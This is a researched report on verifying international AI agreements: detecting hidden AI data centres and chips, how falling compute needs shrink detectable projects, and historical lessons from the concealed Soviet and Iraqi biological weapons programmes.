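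Misidentifying the equipment can cause a worse error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They compare sources to guard against such errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

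The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are a poor guide to the number of chips in a data centre, their type and the power they use. Epoch AI's results suggest that the images can be a fairly good guide to power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Analysts still mostly guess the type of chip from the owner's purchases, and their estimate of the number of chips depends on that guess.

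### The largest known sites

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The table shows four of the largest. The last column is computing capacity divided by IT power.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
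| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has the most power but does about a third less computing per megawatt than the others, probably because Amazon uses its own chips. An analyst who knew only a site's exact power could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by about a third.

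Chips are also becoming more power-efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Google's Omaha site has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and the projection in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* implies nearly 2,300 for the third quarter of 2028. If that is right, a site with the same computing capacity will need well under half the power within two years, which will make it harder to find.

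Observers have plenty of time to notice construction on this scale. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the Abilene site needs around two years, a few thousand construction workers and a plot larger than 450 football pitches. Predicting when a site will be finished is harder. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that Colossus 2 would have a computing capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but a year later the estimate was 1.1 million.

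### How the signs fade in smaller clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten asked at what size each method of finding a data centre stops working. The table combines their findings with the power figures above for the largest cluster. The cost row assumes one kilowatt of IT power per H100-equivalent and uses Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. That estimate comes from very large sites, so it is only a rough guide to small ones.

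| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | 140–150 MW | About 10 MW | About 1 MW | About 100 kW |
| Rough cost | $4 billion | $400 million | $40 million | $4 million |
| Cooling | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Air-cooled chillers | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| Building | Large hall or campus | About 2,000 m² | Small or mid-size commercial building | 12-metre container |
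| Satellite images | Work | Work | Fail | Fail |
| Aircraft and drones | Work | Work | Partly work | Fail |
| Electricity records | Work | Partly work | Partly work | Fail |
| Documents and informants | At least partly work | At least partly work | Partly work | Partly work |

These ratings assume that the owner is not hiding the site. Unlike satellites, aircraft and drones also need access to the country's airspace.

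The limit for satellites comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might have started to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one open study. They take it as evidence that sites of that size can be detected, but not as proof that smaller ones can't, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

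Cooling equipment is a separate reason to expect a limit near there. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre would have rows of tall cooling towers on the ground beside a hall of about 2,000 square metres, the odd combination described earlier. A 1-megawatt site would more likely use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

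Chillers might help to narrow a search, because only 3% of American commercial buildings have central ones, the same as the share of buildings up to 18,500 square metres that have a cooling tower. But 3% of several million buildings is still far too many to inspect. These figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who nevertheless call a chiller on a small or mid-size building unremarkable. At 100 kilowatts, the cooling equipment would not narrow the search, because 43% of commercial buildings have similar air-conditioning units.

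Electricity records can help identify smaller computing sites than satellite images can, because computers run day and night while most offices and shops use much less power after closing. But the smaller the load, the more other sites have the same pattern. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide exceed 100 kilowatts, not counting cold stores and telephone exchanges, which also use power day and night.

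Intercepting communications is of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, which the operator can cut off from the outside. Instruments that detect vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching.

Habib's centrifuge plant uses about as much power as 200 H100-equivalents, which puts it between the two smallest clusters in the table. A 10,000-chip cluster is far more conspicuous, with four times the plant's floor area and about fifty times its power use. If much smaller clusters became dangerous, AI monitors would face the problem nuclear inspectors already have, which is detecting a facility that uses so little power.

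### Counting chips when the buildings are unknown

Monitors who cannot find every building can count chips instead. In Koopmanschap and Barten's calculations, described earlier, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips have a known corporate owner. Of the rest, 1.12 million went to buyers in China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents, so these figures probably measure computing capacity rather than the number of physical chips.

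Much of the 3.36 million probably belongs to ordinary owners. Epoch AI's list of likely owners includes smaller cloud companies, scientific laboratories, state-backed AI projects and firms that buy their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect further work to leave only about a million untraced.

The estimate that mapped buildings hold about 15% of chips is out of date. It dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's catalogue covered 13 sites, all in the United States. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45%, with a range of 30 to 78%. The share tripled as analysts added sites, which suggests that many of the missing chips were in places they had not yet looked at. The catalogue still leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and many below 100 megawatts, so a site may be missing from it without being hidden.

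A million H100-equivalents is roughly the size of Colossus 2. A cluster that large would need about a gigawatt of power and would be extremely hard to hide, so in practice a single hidden site would have to be much smaller than the chip accounts allow. But the accounts alone could not rule out the same chips being split among ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000.

The limit of a million is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates sales from chipmakers' revenue, analysts' work and press reports, and a million is only 5% of the total, so an ordinary error could be that large. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, enough for six clusters of 100,000.

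The subtraction also assumes that known owners are not hiding anything. A government could order a company to move some of its legally bought chips to a secret building without changing the ownership figures. To catch this, inspectors would have to check where the chips are as well as who bought them.

Tracking new chips would make the search for hidden computing capacity more manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, monitors would need to search only once, at the start of an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies can make the chips and partly because developers may learn to spread one training run across many sites.

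### What deliberate concealment changes

Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at finding a deliberately hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and as ineffective at finding one of 10,000 or fewer. They think a cluster of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody can confidently rule out hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000. They say this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

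Some companies already leave few clues, even though they aren't trying to deceive an inspector. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, but it has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model cannot measure it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. Developers also plan ordinary projects under the names of obscure holding companies. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Utilities have no record of the electricity that a site generates for itself, and commercial data centres may increasingly generate their own for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

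A government with control over its press and planning offices could also withhold the news stories and permits that analysts rely on for leads. Large sites can still be visible. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a computing capacity of about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's. But Horinger is a commercial site, and measuring it is easier than finding one of the same size that a government has disguised.

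An undersea cluster would be well hidden once it was running. Teague and colleagues conclude that satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water, and that underwater microphones would do only slightly better. Building it would be much more visible, because few shipyards can make the pressure-resistant hulls and few ships can lay the power cables. Large training runs also need frequent hands-on repairs, which are very difficult underwater and could bring ships back to the site repeatedly.

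For these reasons, Teague and colleagues think undersea sites are less likely to be chosen than underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings. Both alternatives are easier to maintain, and an industrial building can receive equipment and staff without attracting attention. They may be easier to detect than an undersea site once they are running, but their construction is much less noticeable. Monitors who focused on unusual sites might miss a cluster in a converted factory.

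### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent "layers" for checking whether a country is keeping to an agreement. One uses security features inside AI chips to record what the chips do. Another uses network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips. A third could use separate sensors to measure power use and other physical signs, which inspectors could compare with the work the owner reports. The other layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work, including spying and intercepted communications.

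The layers that rely on people are the most direct way to search for hidden sites. A chip feature, network tap or power sensor can show what a known cluster is doing, but it cannot locate a building full of unregistered chips that lack these devices. An employee might reveal the building in an interview or through a whistleblower programme, and an intelligence agency might find it without the host's consent. The paper treats satellite images and public information only as supplements because they are less robust.

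Governments could also start using these methods soonest, since whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. A state could probably evade the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. But nobody knows how well the human methods would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty, and a smaller site needs fewer people who might talk. The scheme covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so it would not cover the smallest cluster in the table, even if inspectors knew where it was.

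## How falling compute requirements shrink a dangerous AI project

A training run that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents 100 days would take 100 of them about 274 years. A cluster that small is very hard to find, but nobody could train a frontier model on it now. That could change, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten write that how urgently we need better detection depends on how fast compute requirements fall and how fast hardware improves.

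Algorithmic efficiency is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. If that compute falls threefold each year, developers could match a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train with 3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 10²⁵ the year after that. Despite the name, the savings also come from better training data.

### Three ways to estimate the rate

Researchers infer the rate from past models, using each one's release date, training compute and test results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a "scaling law", a formula for how prediction errors shrink as models and datasets grow:

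L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then treated later models as if they had more parameters and training text than they really had, and looked for the yearly increase in N and D that best fitted the data. They converted the result into compute using the fact that training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7x reduction a year, usually rounded to 3x. This covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and not later stages such as training a model to reason step by step.

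Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. They then used a simpler formula:

C = k ln(F) + b

C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, and b is the quality of the methods and data. k measures how much capability a developer gains by using more compute with the same methods. It was estimated by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because members of a family are trained in the same way and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

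The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives about 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 family about 20x, and the full uncertainty range is 1x to 50x.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests. Between 2023 and 2025, the median fall was 16x a year, while an average that gives more weight to the better-documented scores was about 60x a year. Results for individual scores range from 2x to 30,000x a year, and some of the trends rest on only two models. Aaron Scher, who did the analysis, estimates that the true rate is about 20x a year, with an 80% chance that it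 is between 2x and 200x.

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how little compute a follower needs to reproduce what someone else has already achieved. Unlike pioneers, followers know that the goal is possible, and they can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Scher included distilled models, while Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded them from their main estimate.

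Scher's choice makes more sense for monitoring a capability that an existing model has, since a secret project could distill that model. If no such model exists yet, the project has nothing to distill, and the slower rates are a better guide. Distillation may not explain the whole gap between the estimates, though, because Ho, Denain and colleagues got similar results when they added distilled models back in.

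A reply to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised other problems. Developers may tune newer models to do well on popular tests, and newer models often save training compute by using more compute when they answer. In a later review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead author of both earlier papers, called the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2x and 50x.

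### From 100,000 chips to 100

If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that now takes 100,000 H100-equivalents will take 100,000/gᵗ after t years. The requirement reaches 100 H100-equivalents when t = ln(1,000)/ln(g). The table gives the results for four of the rates above.

| Yearly fall in compute | Years until 10,000 chips are enough | Years until 1,000 | Years until 100 | Power for the last 100 H100-equivalents, using new chips |
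|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 11 kW |
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 25 kW |
| 16x | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 41 kW |
| 60x | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 55 kW |

The last column adds the effect of better chips, which reduce the electricity each operation takes, whereas algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations in a training run. Epoch AI's growth rates for the largest data centres imply that computing per watt rises by about 1.4x a year. Computing power equal to 100 H100s, which draws about 100 kilowatts today, would therefore draw 11 kilowatts in 6.3 years. This rough figure assumes that the project can get the newest chips, which an agreement would probably track most closely. Computing also gets cheaper, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a growth rate of 1.3x a year for the amount that a given sum buys.

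These results all assume that the rate stays constant, that training takes as long as before, and that the savings still hold in small runs. A project could, however, train for longer to use fewer chips. Training for a year instead of 100 days cuts the number of chips needed by a factor of 3.65, a larger reduction than a year of progress gives at 3x per year.

A badly informed project would take longer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. It concludes that part of the know-how for using less compute is private and may spread more slowly than people often assume. A project that needed 61 times as much compute as the most efficient developer would be almost four years behind if compute requirements fell 3x a year, and about one year behind if they fell 60x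 a year.

Two of Alibaba's Qwen models show how fast training compute requirements can fall. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. The newer model did better on tests when it reasoned before answering, but it then used so many more words that it cost more to run. Without the later stages of training, the two performed about equally. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 40x a year, but Scher picked this one pair partly because both models were unusually efficient.

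Scher also made a forecast for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025 that took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If chips achieve 30% of their peak speed, 100 H100-equivalents would need two years to do that much computation. Scher predicted that by September 2026 somebody would match the model's test score with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the same chips five weeks. The critic thought Scher's method unreliable but still expected a thirteenfold fall in one year, to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about two months on the same chips. The critic also warned that test scores would exaggerate the real progress. These forecasts are awkward to check because the index changes its mix of tests over time.

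If the trend continued for long enough, a project would need only one chip. The number required would fall from 100,000 to one in 10.5 years at 3x a year, or in 2.8 years at 60x a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that controls on computing would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. However, extrapolating this far is very speculative, and there is some evidence that progress would slow before then.

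### Savings that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where these savings came from. They trained small language models, removed particular improvements, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the researchers could explain a saving of less than 100x between 2012 and 2023. The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies 22,000x for the same period.

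Much of the difference seems to come from improvements that help large runs more than small ones. The main one is the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the larger runs of 2023 and estimate that the change of design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

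A capability that now needs 100,000 chips can still come to need fewer. But if savings grow with scale, they are largest for the first improvement and shrink as each improvement makes the run smaller. The last step in the table, from 1,000 chips to 100, could then take much longer than the first.

Small experiments give an idea of how slow progress could become. A saving of 100x over 11 years is about 1.5x a year. At that rate, going from 100,000 chips to 100 would take more than 16 years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, got a similar rate by a different method. They trained models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that efficiency improved by 1.57x a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a factor of 12 and better model designs a factor of 3.7. This is only partly reassuring, because a secret project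 can download public data as easily as anyone else.

These slow rates probably don't apply to a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and such a cluster could do about 50,000 times as much in 100 days. Gundlach and colleagues also used tiny models, and had to extend their LSTM results by a factor of about 100,000 to reach 2023 levels, an extrapolation Ho calls "heroic". Their study leaves out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also suggests faster rates for such a cluster, because it finds that technical progress has had its largest effects below the frontier.

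The biggest past advances in algorithms also needed a lot of compute to develop and test, a University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A small secret project might never find such methods by itself, but it could use them once a large company had published them. An agreement that stopped large experiments everywhere would cut off this source of new methods. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers have favoured methods for large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. Under a long-term limit, they might get better at small runs, which are the hardest for monitors to detect.

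### Running a model that somebody else trained

A project can skip training by using an existing model. Some developers publish their models' parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download, and thieves might copy weights that developers keep private. The project then needs only enough hardware to run the model.

The first requirement is memory. Users often compress each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of accuracy. At that size Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 30 billion parameters, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also fits on one, and it does substantially better than GPT-3, the company's leading model of 2020, on a broad test of academic knowledge. A workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with around 200 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and takes up about 336 gigabytes, so it needs something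 more like a single server with eight H100s, which draws about as much power as a few electric ovens.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of capabilities. Its earlier estimate was three months. The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months. Open models that fit on a laptop are presumably further behind than the strongest ones.

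Even if the compute needed for training fell 60x a year, it would take 1.7 years before a frontier model could be trained on 100 chips. An open-weight model with similar capabilities might be available within eight months and run on one server, and theft of the weights could remove even that delay. For capabilities that developers are willing to publish, the release of weights is therefore a more immediate problem for monitors than falling compute requirements. Falling requirements matter more for capabilities that developers keep private and protect from theft.

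Running a model on a small scale may be enough to do harm. Scher cites research in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and argues that running costs rarely stop a bad actor. The critic replied that costs matter for the hardest tasks that models can now do. A workstation can run only a few copies of a model at a time, so a project that needed thousands of AI agents working together would still need a lot of hardware, and monitors would have a better chance of finding it.

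### The frontier moves too

By the time a small project can match today's best models, other developers should have much better ones. If compute requirements fell 16x a year, 100 chips could do the work of 100,000 after 2.5 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. If that continued, the largest run would use 55 times as much compute after the same 2.5 years. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 points a year on their scale, while better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year with a fixed amount of compute. So a project that never bought another chip would keep improving but fall further behind.

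A fixed capability could become less dangerous as defenders get better models. A software company with the latest model can look for flaws that an older model could exploit and repair them before attackers use them. A small project that caught up two years later would then find those flaws already repaired.

But a stronger model protects people only if somebody uses it to build a defence in time. If a model could guide an unskilled person through making a dangerous pathogen, a stronger model elsewhere would not by itself stop that person. Governments might use the stronger model to design vaccines, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute them, which could take longer than the 1.7 to 2.5 years in the faster rows of the table. Even in computer security, where patches can be made quickly, many owners are slow to install them.

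The argument also depends on the best models continuing to improve, which an agreement to limit AI training might prevent. Developers who obeyed the limit would stop training stronger models, while better methods would keep reducing the compute a hidden project needed to match or surpass their existing ones. Defenders could still run existing models on large, monitored clusters, but they could no longer count on having much better models than their adversaries. Governments could try to slow the fall in compute requirements by also restricting research. Koopmanschap and Barten mention research bans as an option but leave open how much they would help.

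## State biological weapons programmes under civilian cover

A plant that grows bacteria for weapons stands out less than a hall with 10,000 AI chips. Few buildings of the hall's size need so much cooling, whereas vaccine factories and breweries use tanks, pipes and pumps similar to those in a weapons plant. Two governments relied on this similarity in the 1970s and 1980s. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, in an organisation that made medicines. Iraq built its main production plant in the desert and later said it was for animal feed. Foreign intelligence services did not work out the purpose of either the Soviet organisation or the Iraqi plant by watching from outside.

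### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in about 1928, using microbes found in nature. Around 1972, the year it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it started a second programme to create strains more useful as weapons by genetic engineering. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Soviet biologists had encouraged this. Their field had fallen behind, and they stressed its military value to get the new techniques into the country.

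In 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat to do much of its biological weapons work. Officially it was a civilian organisation that developed and made drugs and vaccines. It came under the agency for the microbiological industry, which also ran large plants making protein for animal feed. Its first head was a general, but some of its factories did make ordinary medicines, so the cover story was partly true. Its main institutes included one at Obolensk, south of Moscow, that worked on bacteria, one at Koltsovo in Siberia that worked on viruses, and one in Leningrad that worked on production methods. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was kept ready to produce anthrax in wartime.

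The Ministry of Defence set the tasks and ran its own institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk. Broadly, Biopreparat developed strains and ways of producing them, while the military turned them into weapons, which it tested on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made decisions. Zilinskas writes that they picked up some of what they knew from military colleagues, at work or in relaxed moments.

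Some accounts from the early 1990s put Biopreparat's staff at about 25,000. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, put it at more than 30,000, and the whole Soviet programme at about 60,000. The total depends on whether one counts the military institutes and the people who made medicines in factories that would have switched to weapons only in a war. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a long history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, relies largely on interviews and memoirs because the official records are still secret.

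Vitaly Kataev, an official of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee, kept notes and copies of papers, which the journalist David Hoffman used in *The Dead Hand* (2009). They show senior officials discussing in 1989 and 1990 how to prepare biological sites for possible foreign visits. This is good evidence that the leadership knew it had something to hide, but it does not establish how many people worked at the sites.

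### What Western intelligence saw

Western governments had known about Soviet military work on biological weapons for decades. In 1945 American forces captured two German intelligence officers who had collected information from Soviet prisoners of war. Zilinskas considers much of this information useful, though some was wrong. Satellites later photographed guarded military compounds and the test island. In 1975 the *Boston Globe* reported that American officials suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the new treaty at several plants. An anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 strengthened the suspicion. By 1984 the US Defense Department was saying publicly that the Soviet Union had at least seven biological warfare centres under strict military control.

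The Americans were right that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but they looked for military sites and missed the civilian half of the programme. Satellite photographs of the laboratories at Obolensk could not show how they differed from a drug company's. Some Western experts also doubted that biological weapons were worth having, since the United States had given up its own in 1969. Others doubted that Soviet biologists could manage genetic engineering. Soviet biology was backward, but according to Zilinskas this was one of the reasons for the programme. Western governments did not learn what Biopreparat was for until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain.

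### Al Hakam

Iraq's programme was tiny by comparison. By Iraq's own later account, the programme had 10 staff at the end of 1985 and about 18 a couple of years later. Iraq first produced agents at existing sites, but wanted a larger plant further from Baghdad. Between March and December 1988 it built one, Al Hakam, about 60 kilometres from the city.

No foreign company worked at Al Hakam, and Iraq ordered the site's equipment in the names of other organisations. For one fermenter, a tank in which microbes multiply, it gave the supplier a certificate that named a different site. *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, by UNMOVIC, the UN body that took over inspections in Iraq in 1999, attributes these precautions to Iraq's experience at its chemical weapons complex near Samarra. Foreign companies had done much of the building there, and their presence had exposed the complex's purpose.

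The plant was cheap for a weapons project. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* puts Iraq's declared spending on the whole programme in 1988 at about $63 million, though it calls the conversion from Iraqi dinars very rough. That is about a sixth of the rough cost of a 10,000-chip AI cluster. Iraq spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chemical weapons and hundreds of millions more on missiles.

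The American-led coalition did not know what the Al Hakam plant was, so it did not bomb it in 1991. Of the five sites that the programme's parent organisation used, coalition aircraft attacked only Salman Pak, near Baghdad. They also hit a veterinary laboratory at Abu Ghraib that the coalition suspected of weapons work. Iraq had moved a set of fermenters from that laboratory to Al Hakam about two years earlier.

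### Why inspectors did not recognise the plants

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied, except on nuclear weapons, which the IAEA handled. Iraq denied having biological weapons, and in May 1991 it declared Al Hakam as a civilian plant that would make vaccines or single-cell protein (dried yeast or other microbes used as animal feed). The inspectors therefore knew where the plant was and only had to establish its purpose.

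Iraq prepared for inspectors by removing records, decontaminating buildings, rearranging equipment and rehearsing its explanations. When inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991, they still noticed a lot that was odd for a feed factory. Air defences surrounded it, its bunker-like buildings stood far apart, it had been built in a great hurry, and there was little economic reason to make feed there. But a laboratory found no trace of weapons agents in the inspectors' samples.

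The inspectors also thought that the plant's safety equipment was too poor for work with dangerous microbes. They were judging it by the standards of their own laboratories, and Iraq later explained that it had accepted some risk to its staff. At the time, they rightly concluded that Iraq might have planned Al Hakam as the next stage of a weapons programme, but they had no evidence that it had been used that way.

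The inspectors made a clearer mistake at Al Dawrah, on the edge of Baghdad. A foreign company had built the plant there to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, which is common in Iraq. In 1990 Iraq stopped making vaccine there, put up a few brick walls and used the plant to make botulinum toxin. The inspectors recognised that the plant could make weapons agents, but judged it legitimate because they saw no change to the original design. They missed a third site, an agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah, entirely.

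In October 1991, a team of chemical weapons inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. Some had black stripes and an unusual coating inside, but the team took them for chemical bombs.

Foreign intelligence did little to help UNSCOM find the programme's sites. Governments gave it a list of suspected biological sites, but inspectors found that none of the ones they visited had been part of the programme. The list omitted Al Hakam, Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah, which had been part of it.

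### Following the growth media

The breakthrough came from tracing Iraq's purchases of equipment and growth media, the ready-made food that laboratories and factories buy for bacteria. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all its evidence and tried to draw up a material balance for both, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. Inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis.

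Inspectors began with Iraq's imports. In April, UNSCOM (1995) reported that an Iraqi purchasing office had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988. The office officially belonged to the Ministry of Trade but bought for the research centre that ran the biological weapons programme. When inspectors looked for the media in Iraq, they found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left about 17 tonnes missing.

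Iraq said it had bought all 39 tonnes for hospitals, which grow bacteria from patients' samples to diagnose infections. It blamed the size of the order on a one-off mistake. UNSCOM checked this explanation against what hospitals used.

| | Hospital use in Iraq | The 1988 imports |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Less than 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packages | 0.1–1 kg, because media spoil quickly once opened | Drums of 25–100 kg |
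| Types | A wide range | A few types, not including those hospitals used most |
| Buyer | The Health Ministry's own import office | The weapons programme's purchasing office |

At 200 kilograms a year, hospitals would have taken 195 years to use the imports, which the manufacturer guaranteed for only four or five years. The types and packaging were also wrong for hospital use, which an ordering mistake would not explain even if it explained the quantity. The types Iraq had chosen were suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism, and Iraq admitted having studied those bacteria for military purposes.

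Iraq also had to explain the missing 17 tonnes. It said it had sent them to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of them, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. None had gone to places without riots, such as the Baghdad region. But Iraq had not sent the affected hospitals any replacements, although it still had tonnes of the same media in good condition.

As proof, Iraq produced documents showing that the Health Ministry had received the media and passed some of it on. It later admitted to having "recreated" these documents, and said the originals were lost or destroyed. Iraq's other purchases were also evidence against a one-off mistake. It had bought more media in 1989 and 1990, and inspectors found some of it in large packages. Meanwhile, the Health Ministry had kept placing its usual small orders, buying a few kilograms of two types only months after the other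 office had bought 2¼ tonnes of them.

*Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, The Trench's summary of a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives different totals: 42 tonnes imported, 22 found and 20 missing. Those figures cover all imports before 1991, while UNSCOM's cover only 1988. The extra three tonnes are probably the purchases of 1989 and 1990, though this isn't stated in either source. The difference hardly affects the argument, because hospitals would have taken 85 years to use 17 tonnes and 100 years to use 20.

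### The admission of July 1995

UNSCOM told Iraq in February 1995 that it believed Al Hakam was a weapons plant. Iraq denied this, and the following month it submitted a new declaration that again described a small defensive research programme with 10 staff. On 1 July it admitted that it had made biological weapons agents in bulk at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons.

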